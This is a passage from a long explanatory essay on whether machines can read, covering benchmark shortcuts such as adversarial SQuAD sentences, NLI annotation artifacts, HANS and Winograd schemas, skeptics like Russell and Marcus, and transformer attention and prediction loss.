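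The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4% on a harsh version of the test, which tries up to five added sentences and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. People's scores also fell on this version, from 92.6% to 79.5%, partly because anyone is more likely to make a mistake in five tries than in one. With a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2% and the sixteen models scored between 30% and 56%. When the four main models went from a right answer to a wrong one on the harsh version, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

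Jia and Liang called this weakness *overstability*, in which a model gives the same answer even when the meaning changes. Talk to Books had the opposite problem, since rewording the question about Judas without changing its meaning changed the results. Systems that match words can easily have both problems.

Retraining helped less than it first seemed to. A model trained on paragraphs with added sentences went from 34.8% to 70.4% on the harsh test. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the same model scored 39.2%. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and to reject false answers it had seen in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

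SQuAD's makers took the criticism seriously, and one of them, Liang, had co-written much of it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) noted that systems tend to guess when the passage doesn't contain the answer, and added unanswerable questions to the test.

### Does one sentence follow from another?

*Natural language inference* tests ask whether a conclusion definitely follows from a given sentence, contradicts it, or may or may not be true. They look harder to pass by matching words, since answering seems to require comparing two meanings. The largest datasets were SNLI (2015) and its successor MultiNLI. Crowd workers saw a sentence and wrote one conclusion of each type. A set from SNLI starts from "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock":

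| Label | Conclusion a worker wrote |
|---|---|
| Follows | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| May be true | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
| Contradicts | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the conclusions without their premises. It labeled 67% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it labeled about 53% correctly, compared with 35% for the most common label.

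Workers had fallen into habits when writing conclusions. To write one that followed from the original sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones. To write one that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause, which also made the sentence longer. To write one that contradicted the original, they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, because sleeping rules out most activities. Some habits probably came from the instructions, whose sample conclusion for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs that a conclusion followed.

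Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into an easy set, which the classifier had got right, and a hard set, which it had got wrong. The best of three strong models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers, including Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, concluded that people had overestimated progress and that the task remained a hard open problem. Still, 72.7% is far above the third that guessing would get, and the wording of the conclusion is often misleading in the hard questions, so the model was gaining something from comparing the two sentences.

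Other inference datasets share SNLI's flaw. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes another group's finding that a model shown only the conclusion does better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten such datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in conclusions written by language models, so having machines write the examples doesn't solve the problem.

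A model could also look at both sentences and still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models accept a conclusion when its words overlap with the given sentence in certain ways. They built a test called HANS, with 10,000 examples for each of three kinds of overlap. In half of the examples the shortcut gives the right answer and in half it gives the wrong one. These are examples where it fails:

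| Shortcut: accept the conclusion if... | Given sentence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the given sentence | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the given sentence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the given sentence | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

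McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a transformer that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text, and then tested them on HANS. All four did well on MultiNLI's own test set, where BERT scored about 84%. On HANS they were nearly always correct when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. BERT scored 0% on swaps such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and three linguists 97%. The crowd workers found the sentences confusing, but they did about equally well whether or not the conclusion followed, so they weren't making the models' mistake.

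The training data explains a lot of this. Among MultiNLI training examples where all the conclusion's words appear in the given sentence, the conclusion follows in 2,158 and doesn't follow in 261. Other research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues thought MultiNLI had not shown it how that distinction bears on inference. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the training set, nearly all the models did very well on HANS. The improvement only partly carried over to sentence types held out of training. BERT handled new sentences that began with an adverb, but got 0% on passive sentences where the conclusion did follow, probably because it had seen many passives where the conclusion didn't.

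Better-chosen examples fixed much of the failure behind the 0% scores without any new idea about meaning, although someone who holds premise 4 could cite those scores as a failure of composition, like TextRunner's claim about Iraq. The experiment does not show whether a model needs such examples for every construction in the language. If it does, the fix would take about as much work as the hand-written rules of the 1970s.

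### Arguments about Google

The most extreme result came from a test of argument. An example has a claim, "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, "People can choose not to use Google". The system has to pick the assumption that connects them:

- Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- All other search engines redirect to Google.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), by Ivan Habernal and colleagues, introduced a test in which a system picks the assumption that makes an argument work. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, because otherwise people would have no real choice. Habernal and colleagues concluded that looking at words or phrases would not solve the test. Most systems in a later competition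 scored under 60%, where guessing gives 50%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao were therefore surprised that BERT's best run reached 77%. People without training scored 80%.

BERT's best run still got 71% when it was given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. There was no longer any argument to comprehend, so the model had to be using something in the assumptions themselves. One cue was the word "not". Across the whole dataset, "not" appears in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of the examples, and that assumption is the right one in 61% of those cases. A program that follows this cue and guesses otherwise would get 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. In the test set the cue works only 52% of the time, so BERT must have relied mostly on subtler combinations of words.

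Doing better than chance from the two assumptions alone could have an innocent explanation. A person could do it too, because it is false that all other search engines redirect to Google, and the writer is more likely to have meant the true assumption. Niven and Kao's next step also deals with this. For each example, they added a copy with the same reason but the opposite claim, in this case "Google is a harmful monopoly", which makes the right assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each assumption is right once and wrong once, so a system that ignores the claim gets exactly one of the two examples right.

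On this version, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension" and that researchers should use only the balanced test. Their data supports the conclusion about BERT when it is trained on 1,210 examples, which is very few. In 5 of 20 runs on the original test, it failed to learn anything. Niven and Kao also noticed that Habernal and colleagues had once doubled their training set in the same way, unknowingly removing the shortcut, and found that their models did no better than guessing.

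### Winograd schemas

The Winograd Schema Challenge had a similar control from the start. In Terry Winograd's original example, the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because *they* feared violence, or because *they* advocated violence. Changing the verb changes who "they" are, so the words the two sentences share cannot reveal the answer. Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2011 as a test of reference that would require common sense, and the standard set had 285 examples with two possible answers each.

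Progress on the Winograd Schema Challenge was slow and then very fast. The first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018, or about 163 right answers against about 143 by guessing. In 2019 RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 90.1% after further training on similar problems. Both figures come from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which treats the test as defeated without human-level intelligence. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis, Marcus, Leora Morgenstern and colleagues, also accepted that the test had been defeated. Davis and Morgenstern had helped to design it, and they and their co-authors now described the schemas as sentences that "seem to require" commonsense knowledge.

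The control in the design is weaker than it looks because the word that changes can itself be a cue. Text about demonstrators probably mentions advocacy more often than text about councilmen does, so a model could rely on that association without working out why anyone refuses a permit.

WinoGrande (2019) was an attempt to remove such cues. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), WinoGrande's makers collected about 44,000 examples from crowd workers and then filtered them by program. RoBERTa turned each example into a vector, and many simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data, tried to answer from the vectors alone. The program removed examples that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, repeating this until 12,282 were left. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), people scored 94% on WinoGrande and the best model at its release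 scored 79.1%, well below the 90% that models had reached on the original schemas. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%.

The implications for premise 4 depend on what the schemas measured. If they measured understanding of reference, then pretraining on a lot of text produced most of that understanding within about a year, without a new theory. If they didn't, then some of the people most convinced that machines lacked understanding had tried for years to write a test for it and failed. Either answer is awkward for someone who holds the premise, though the second doesn't refute it.

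### GLUE and SuperGLUE

By 2017 Bowman wanted a broader test of whether computers could understand English, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019). He and his colleagues published that test, GLUE, in April 2018. It combined nine tasks, including inference and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, into one score. The best early systems scored 69 out of 100, and BERT scored 80.5 that October, according to an excerpt of the article at the Genetic Literacy Project.

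*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that models had passed the level of non-expert humans on GLUE about a year after GLUE's release, which left little room to measure further progress. It replaced GLUE with harder tasks, one of which used Winograd schemas. Models passed SuperGLUE's human baseline of 89.8 in less than two years. By early January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa had scored 90.3 and a Google model 90.2.

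Bowman and his colleagues had presented both as tests of general-purpose language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) objects that this framing suggests that success on a particular set of tasks is progress towards a full solution. The objection is fair, because nobody had shown that the tasks were a representative sample of what readers do. Several of the tasks also had the same format as inference datasets, whose shortcuts were known by then. In 2019 the researcher Matt Gardner told a workshop that reading benchmarks couldn't "convince a reasonable researcher that machines can read". He proposed tests with no training set of their own, so that a system couldn't learn the habits of the people who wrote the questions.

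SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE and the original Winograd schemas are no longer informative about new models. Scores are at or near the ceiling, and the questions have been on the web for years, often with their answers, so they may have been in a model's pretraining data. WinoGrande scores also have little room to rise. A bad score on HANS or on the balanced arguments would still reveal a weakness, but a good one could come from memorization. The methods are still useful because anyone can write new questions, hide half of the input or reverse the claim, and see whether the model's answers change as they should.

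## The claim at its clearest, 2016 to early 2020

While reading systems were passing the human scores on SQuAD and GLUE, several well-known researchers explained in books and interviews why they thought human-level AI still needed new ideas. One of them was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. Russell warned that people might one day lose control of machines more capable than themselves, so he had little reason to exaggerate what was missing.

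### A chemistry textbook

In an interview for Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Russell says that many of the building blocks for human-level AI already exist. Researchers have known for decades how to store knowledge as logical statements and reason over it. They also have probabilistic programming, which combines a formal description of some part of the world with uncertain evidence. His example is a system that helps monitor the nuclear test-ban treaty. People wrote down what they knew about how seismic waves travel, how noisy the signals are and where the detectors are. The program then uses each day's signals to work out what events took place, how deep they were and which might be nuclear explosions.

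Experts had to write that description by hand. Russell thought the field lacked a clear way to get from ordinary language to "knowledge structures upon which reasoning processes can operate", and he proposed a test. A machine should read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, without multiple choice, for the right reasons and with its derivations shown. If the method was principled, the machine could go on to textbooks of physics, biology and materials science. Project Halo had attempted something similar in the early 2000s, but specialists did the reading.

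The conditions exclude much of what was considered success at the time. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence was developing a program called Aristo to take New York State's school science exams. MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Goes Up Against Fourth Graders on Science Tests* (2015) describes a question about the season in which a rabbit's fur is thickest. Aristo could answer it because a study guide had mentioned that bears grow thicker pelts in winter, and the program had stored the fact that rabbits are also mammals. By September 2019 Aristo scored over 90% on the eighth-grade exam, but only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams. It chose among supplied answers and did not have to derive anything.

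Russell was wary of exam results in general. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he told the physicist Sean Carroll in the podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* that Noriko Arai had trained a system to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam although it understood none of the questions. Arai's system, the Todai Robot, never passed that exam, but Russell evidently thought a pass would have proved little. He said anyone could put in millions of questions with their answers and hope that each new question resembled an old one.

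This worry applies to his own test too, for a reason he didn't mention. If a model is trained on the web, its training data may include thousands of solved chemistry problems. A good score would then show that it can do chemistry, but not that it learned any from the textbook. An examiner could check by using a textbook on material that is new to the model, or by comparing its scores with and without the book.

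Russell stated premise 1 in its strongest form. He told Ford that as soon as machines could read, they could read every book ever written, and that a general AI past kindergarten reading level would quickly go beyond anything a human being had done.

He did not think deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would get there alone. He argued that nobody has billions of examples of factory-building to train on, and that building a factory takes knowledge and plans. He also compared a neural network to an electrical circuit, saying that people write payroll software in programming languages because the same software drawn as a circuit would run to billions of pages.

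Both arguments have gaps. People have written a great deal about how to build factories, and the dispute was over whether a network could learn from that writing. The payroll argument shows that nobody would want to write such a circuit by hand, but it leaves open whether training could find one. It also may not apply to a network that works in many steps and writes down intermediate results.

Language was only one item on Russell's list. In an interview about his book Human Compatible, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he named four kinds of system that researchers still had to invent:

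- systems that understand human language in a real rather than superficial way;
- systems that manage their own thinking, so that they think about what is useful;
- systems that learn concepts and theories cumulatively, building on what they already know;
- systems that reason and plan over long periods.

Russell called planning the most important of these. Driving to work takes tens of millions of muscle commands, and people do it by thinking at many levels at once, from a touch on the steering wheel to the whole trip. He also told Ford that superhuman tools for military or corporate strategy might come before machines that read complex text. So he accepted premise 3, since he wouldn't have called a system human-level if it couldn't read, but he did not think reading had to come before every other advance.

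### Moonshine

When Ford asked for a date, Russell said that breakthroughs like these "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", so he couldn't make a quantitative prediction. He explained this with a story from nuclear physics, which he tells at more length in *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019).

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the proton, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists knew that atomic nuclei stored enormous amounts of energy, but most thought nobody could tap it. The next morning in London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it as it repels a proton. If a nucleus hit by one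 neutron releases two, those can set off two more nuclei, then four, and so on. Russell puts the time between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea at about 16 hours.

A forecaster in 1933 could not have predicted that morning's events from anything measurable, such as the size of laboratories. Russell inferred that a missing idea in AI might also be found at any time, and that it is unwise to bet on "never," even when the leading expert does.

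The story is weaker as a guide to timing. In *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017), Russell said that AI could not advance overnight in the same way, because it needed more than one breakthrough, and that physicists took another five or six years to demonstrate a chain reaction. Szilard did not know in 1933 which element would work, and scientists did not discover that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938. The example is also unusually quick. Some of Bar-Hillel's colleagues were calling for a radical change of approach to machine translation in 1962, and by Russell's account the key idea about language was still missing 56 years later.

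Russell told Ford that the main ideas behind modern speech and image recognition dated from the late 1980s and early 1990s. He said it was somewhat surprising that researchers had had the right tools for decades without using them properly. The gains came from applying large datasets, very large networks and the latest hardware to those old ideas. This was a counterexample to Russell's own claim, though he did not treat it as one. Someone who had said in 2005 that recognizing objects in photographs needed a breakthrough unrelated to data or machines would have been wrong, and Russell did not explain how he knew that language was different.

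In February 2020 he was more specific about language. He told Alex Woodson (2020) of the Carnegie Council that researchers had figured out vision in roughly the 2010s, and that he thought they would figure out language, though not perfectly, in the 2020s. He remained sure that existing technology would not surpass human intelligence just by improving, and said researchers first had to solve problems such as how to combine knowledge with learning.

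### Mr. Thompson's pocket

Marcus and Davis made a more detailed case in Rebooting AI. Their main example is the wallet story that the 2018 question-answering model had done badly on. In it, nine-year-old Almanzo asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook, an old word for a wallet. Mr. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it.

To say why he slapped his pocket, a reader has to follow what Mr. Thompson believes from moment to moment:

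1. Before the question, he thinks the wallet is in his pocket.
2. The question makes him realize that it might not be.
3. He slaps the pocket to check.
4. He feels no wallet there, and concludes that he has lost it.

The passage states none of this directly. Readers infer it from what they know, for example that people can drop things without noticing, that they care about money and often keep it in a pocket, and that they can feel from outside whether a pocket is empty. Readers also draw different conclusions when the facts change. If Almanzo had found his own grandmother's wallet, Mr. Thompson would have had no reason to panic. If a robber had taken the wallet at knifepoint, Mr. Thompson would not have needed Almanzo to tell him it was gone.

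Almanzo then holds out the wallet and asks, "Is this it?" Marcus and Davis point out that "this" refers to the wallet in his hand and "it" to the one Mr. Thompson has lost. They turn out to be the same wallet, but a reader needs to keep them apart to understand the question.

Marcus and Davis hold that reading means building a *cognitive model*, which is much the same as a situation model. With one, a reader can work out that if Mr. Thompson had felt a bulge where he expected his wallet, he would presumably have told Almanzo that the wallet belonged to someone else. They wrote that nobody could ask a deep learning system a counterfactual question like this, because "it's not even part of the paradigm". They said Google Translate never builds such a model "because it can't", and concluded, "Statistics are no substitute for real-world understanding."

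Another of Marcus and Davis's examples involved negation. Someone had asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the nearest fast food restaurant that was not McDonald's, and Siri listed three McDonald's. Marcus and Davis explained that this mistake was to be expected, because a network can learn that "king" and "queen" go together from how often they occur near each other, but Wendy's and Burger King have no particular association with the word "not". An ordinary program would list fast food restaurants and remove the McDonald's branches. They argued that deep learning had developed around avoiding this kind of operation.

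Marcus and Davis also thought it had no direct way to handle compositionality. In August 2018 they asked Google Translate for the French of "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays". It used *fonctionne*, the verb for a working machine, instead of *travaille*, the verb for a working person. The subject of "works" is the electrician, but the word just before it is "telephone". By March 2019 the program translated the sentence correctly, but it made the same mistake again when they left off the full stop, put the sentence in brackets or changed the electrician to an engineer. They expected problems of this kind to continue as long as the algorithm stayed fundamentally the same.

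This is good evidence about the products of 2018 and 2019. Marcus and Davis's further claim that such systems "can't" read rests on their account of how networks learn, and they had no proof that a larger network trained on more text would fail in the same ways. They acknowledged that classical AI handled composition better but needed people to write its rules by hand, and that a rule for "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth" might miss "The moon lies roughly 240,000 miles away from the earth". They thought machines would read one day, probably by combining neural networks and classical AI with a store of common sense that neither had.

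### The claims as predictions

None of these authors said what would convince them they were wrong, so the table restates their claims in a form that evidence could count against.

| Claim | Prediction | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's textbook test | No system made by enlarging known methods will learn chemistry from a textbook and solve open exam problems with valid derivations | One does so on material that is new to it, and does clearly worse without the book |
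| Russell on data and machines | Language understanding will improve when someone has a new idea, so trends in data and computing won't predict it | It improves steadily and predictably as one design gets more data and computing |
| The wallet story | Deep learning systems won't reliably answer questions whose answers a story only implies | They do as well as ordinary readers on newly written stories, including versions with one fact changed |
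| "Not" | Systems without built-in list operations will keep mishandling negation | They handle new requests containing "not" about as well as requests without it |
| Compositionality | They will keep mixing up which words belong together, and a fix for one sentence won't carry over to similar ones | Their answers stay right when someone changes the nouns, the wording or the punctuation |
| Counterfactual questions | They can't work out what would have happened if part of a story had gone differently | They answer sensibly about new stories, and the answers change suitably with the supposition |
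| "Statistics are no substitute" | A network that learns statistical patterns won't build a model of a story's people and objects | Researchers find such a model inside a network and show that altering it alters the answers |

These predictions have no deadline, so evidence can refute them but never finally confirm them. "Known methods" has to mean the methods known when Russell, Marcus and Davis were writing. The transformer dates from 2017, before either book, so if transformers later succeeded, nobody could call that design the missing idea. A success that combined a transformer with a new invention would be harder to judge.

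The wallet row may be the fairest test, because Marcus and Davis said in advance which questions a good reader should answer and which changes should alter the answers.

### The barrier of meaning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Portland State University, made the argument to a wider public in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, a New York Times essay published in November 2018. The phrase came from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had wondered whether AI would ever crash the barrier of meaning. Mitchell's phone had transcribed "the bareheaded man" as "the bear headed man". Google Translate had turned "I put the pig in the pen" into French with *stylo*, the word for a writing pen, the same mistake Bar-Hillel had described 58 years earlier.

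Mitchell thought such errors arose because the machines lacked the knowledge of situations that people use to rule out absurd readings. She expected progress to require a step back from ever larger networks and datasets, and a return to studying how people understand things. Her view is close to premise 4, though she also thought the missing ideas would probably come from research on human minds. The pig example supports her on the state of the technology in 2018. It doesn't help much in choosing between remedies, because a system that used more of the surrounding text and was trained on many more sentences about pigs might also choose the right meaning of "pen".

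In *How to Know if Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization*, a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni looked for early signs that human-level AI was near. Etzioni had led the work on TextRunner and by then ran the Allen Institute. He called the signs canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. One would be a machine that could formulate its own learning problems, because people still did that for every system, including the program that had beaten the world's best Go players. His other examples were cars that drive themselves as well as people do and AI doctors, who would have to understand patients, not only read their scans.

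Etzioni did not count the Turing test among the canaries, because a machine that could pass for a person in conversation would show that human-level AI had already arrived. On this view, full command of language comes too late to serve as a warning. Russell, however, treated it as one of several things that had to come before human-level AI. The two positions are compatible if understanding comes in degrees, and Etzioni's AI doctor would already need a good deal of it.

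### The case for more text

People who disagreed had a manifesto from 2009, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, in which Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all at Google, argued that simple models trained on a great deal of data beat elaborate models trained on less. Google had by then published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text. The paper advised researchers to stop looking for an elegant theory of language and to learn from the text that people produce anyway. Norvig's part in this is striking because he had written the textbook with Russell and, as *Rebooting AI* mentions, his doctoral thesis was about getting machines to understand stories.

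Halevy and colleagues argued that speech recognition and translation had succeeded where other tasks had failed because people produce examples of them every day, by transcribing broadcasts and translating documents. Marcus and Davis agreed about translation. Programs had learned it from sources like the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and the results amazed "even skeptics like us". But they wrote that nobody had a comparable collection of questions with their answers, and that any collection would be a tiny sample of what people might ask.

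Researchers at OpenAI had an answer to that objection. A language model has only one task to learn, predicting text, and any written page is an example of it. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (February 2019), which introduced GPT-2, Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever and their co-authors pointed out that web pages are full of incidental demonstrations of other tasks. For example, someone quotes a French sentence and explains it in English, or answers a question that another person asked. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to do such tasks because doing them helps it predict the text.

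For example, suppose the Elsie sentence is followed by "So Elsie left a message for her", and the model has to predict the next word. It should give "aunt" a high probability, and it can do that more reliably if it has kept track of who called whom. In the wallet example, a model that predicts what Mr. Thompson says after slapping his pocket will do better if it somehow represents that the pocket is empty. On this argument, the statistics of text are partly statistics about the situations people write about, and a good enough predictor has to capture some of them.

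In a suggestive 2017 experiment at OpenAI, Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. They found a single unit whose value tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and by fixing that value they could make the network write praise or complaints. The network had learned something about the reviewer's opinion because opinions affect which words come next.

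But the mood of a review affects a large share of its words, so tracking it greatly improves a network's predictions. Mr. Thompson's belief about his pocket affects only a few words in one story. In 2019 nobody knew whether training at a larger scale would lead a network to track something like that, and GPT-2 did not settle the question. OpenAI said GPT-2's performance on most tasks was still far from usable. In January 2020 Marcus gave it a text about six frogs on a log, in which two leave and three join, and its continuation put the number at seventeen. He took answers like this as evidence that predicting words does not produce a model of the situation.

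### A missing idea inside a forecast

Let L be the year in which someone finds the missing idea about language, and H the year of human-level AI. If premises 3 and 4 are true, H can't come before L. So for any year t,

P(H ≤ t) ≤ P(L ≤ t)

A forecaster can't be more confident that human-level AI will arrive by 2040 than that the idea it depends on will be found by then, however fast chips improve and datasets grow. If those trends don't help estimate the probability of finding the idea, the forecaster has to guess it from the history of ideas or from a feeling about how close people are.

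Russell supplied the numbers for such a guess. He told Carroll that about half a dozen major breakthroughs remained, and he had told Ford that the missing ones were comparable to a dozen that AI had seen in its first sixty years. A dozen in sixty years is one every five years, and at that rate six more would take 30 years, or until about 2050. If breakthroughs arrive at random, the standard deviation of that wait is 5 × √6, or about 12 years. Russell's own guess was later, towards the end of the century, and he acknowledged that the system might still not work once all the pieces were in place. He had told Ford that he expected human-level AI in his children's lifetime.

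On this arithmetic, removing language from the list would bring the date forward by only five years. Solving language with more data and computing, and without a new idea, would matter more, because it would cast doubt on how Russell compiled the list. The other five items might then be solved the same way.

Because the idea came with no date, it also supported opposite advice about what to do in the meantime. Etzioni took the absence of warning signs as a reason to think that people had plenty of time. Russell wanted work on controlling superhuman AI to start at once, because its date was unknown and nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes, he wrote that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

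## Transformers and scaling, 2017 to 2023

The network design behind today's language models came out of machine translation, the field in which Bar-Hillel had decided that a computer would need a universal encyclopedia. In 2016 the leading translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The computer has to finish each word before starting the next, and anything it needs to know about the first word must be carried through every step in between. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, which drops the running summary and connects every word directly to every other word. The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips and beat the best earlier English-to-German result by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

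Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer mainly to train faster and to connect distant words more easily, and they claimed nothing about understanding. OpenAI and Google soon trained transformers on ordinary text, with predicting words as the only task.

### The objective and the attention formula

A language model first splits a text into tokens x₁, …, x_T, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). Training lowers the *loss*:

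L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and its formula has no term for grammar, meaning or truth. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61. After each batch of text, the training program slightly changes every parameter (an adjustable number in the network) in the direction that lowers L.

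Inside a transformer, each token starts as a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs, plus a second vector that encodes its position. A stack of layers then changes these vectors. In each layer, learned matrices turn every token's vector into three others, called the query, the key and the value. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, they go into the attention formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

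For a single token, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take the dot product of its query with every token's key. Vectors that point the same way give a large number.
2. Divide by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the keys. Without this step the products in long vectors get so large that training has little effect on them.
3. Apply the softmax, which exponentiates the numbers and divides each by their total, so that they become positive weights adding up to 1.
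4. Add up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight, and add the result to the token's own vector.

Here is an example for "she" in "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer". The numbers are invented, and I leave out most of the words. Suppose each vector has only two entries. The first is high for a female person, and the second is positive for someone who receives a call and negative for someone who makes one. Suppose also that an earlier layer has passed information from "didn't answer" to "she", which gives "she" the query (2, 1).

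| Word | Key | Dot product with (2, 1) | Divided by √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aunt | (2, 1) | 5 | 3.54 | 0.79 |
| Elsie | (2, −1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.19 |
| phone | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

About four fifths of the attention weight for "she" goes to "aunt". If the sentence ended "but she didn't get an answer", the query would be (2, −1), and the weights of "aunt" and "Elsie" would swap.

The keys in this example already mark who was calling whom, which is the hard part. An earlier layer would have had to derive that from "tried to reach". In a real network, there are dozens or hundreds of entries, nobody assigns them meanings, and training has to find matrices that produce the right result. The formula makes such a solution possible but doesn't guarantee it. Vaswani and colleagues saw something similar in their translation model, which ran eight attention calculations, or heads, side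 by side in each layer. In an example they picked, two heads in the fifth of six layers put sharply focused weights on a few words when processing "its". The researchers tentatively described these heads as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", that is, in working out what a pronoun refers to.

The illustration also applies only to a network that attends in both directions. A model that predicts the next token must not have access to it, so a mask sets the attention weights of all later tokens to zero. The two versions of the Elsie sentence have the same first twelve words, so such a model computes the same vector for "she" in both. It can identify "she" only at a later word, such as "answer", where it can attend to "she", "aunt" and "reach" together.

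After attention, each layer applies its own small network to each token's vector separately. With the usual proportions, these networks hold about two thirds of the layers' parameters.

### Where the missing pieces could come from

Russell, Marcus and Davis thought machines lacked a way to work out what words mean, keep track of who and what a text is about, and use knowledge that the text leaves out. A transformer has a place for each of these abilities, but that doesn't mean it has learned them.

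A transformer represents word meaning with vectors that depend on context. Older programs often gave "pen" one vector for all its senses. A transformer also starts with one vector for "pen", but by the last layer that vector has taken in information from "box", "John" and "toy" in Bar-Hillel's example, so it can differ from the vector for "pen" next to "inkstand". This is close to Weaver's suggestion, but Bar-Hillel's objection still applies because the network also needs information such as the usual size of a toy box.

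That knowledge would have to be in the parameters. If people write about children climbing into playpens and about pens running out of ink, then parameters that reflect these facts give better predictions, and training pushes towards them. Nobody has to list the facts, a step Bar-Hillel thought impossible. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-2 short factual questions without giving it any text to look them up in. It named Charles Darwin as the writer of *The Origin of Species*, with a probability of 83%, and wrongly named California as the largest US state by land area, with 59%. GPT-2 got 4.1% of the test questions right, so in 2019 its parameters were a very poor source of facts. The smallest version of the model scored no more than 1.0%, the score of a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question.

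Attention can link words in a text that refer to the same person, such as "she" and "aunt" in the example. GPT-2 could draw on the previous 1,024 tokens. The attention formula does not establish whether "aunt" is also connected to anyone in the world.

Compositionality is harder to attribute to one part of the network. The position vectors let it distinguish a sentence in which Elsie calls from one in which her aunt calls, and each layer can combine what the layer below has combined. But no part forces the network to match a verb with its grammatical subject rather than the nearest noun, and BERT made this kind of error on the HANS test.

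### Why prediction might require a model of what happened

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, became the best-known defender of the idea that learning to predict text is enough to produce understanding. In a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, he gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the criminal on the last page. To predict the next word well, he argued, a language model has to have understood the plot. His general point was that predicting text well enough requires a model of what produced it.

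Part of this is mathematics. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token, given everything that produces text, and q the model's. Then the expected loss splits into two terms:

L = H(p) + D(p‖q)

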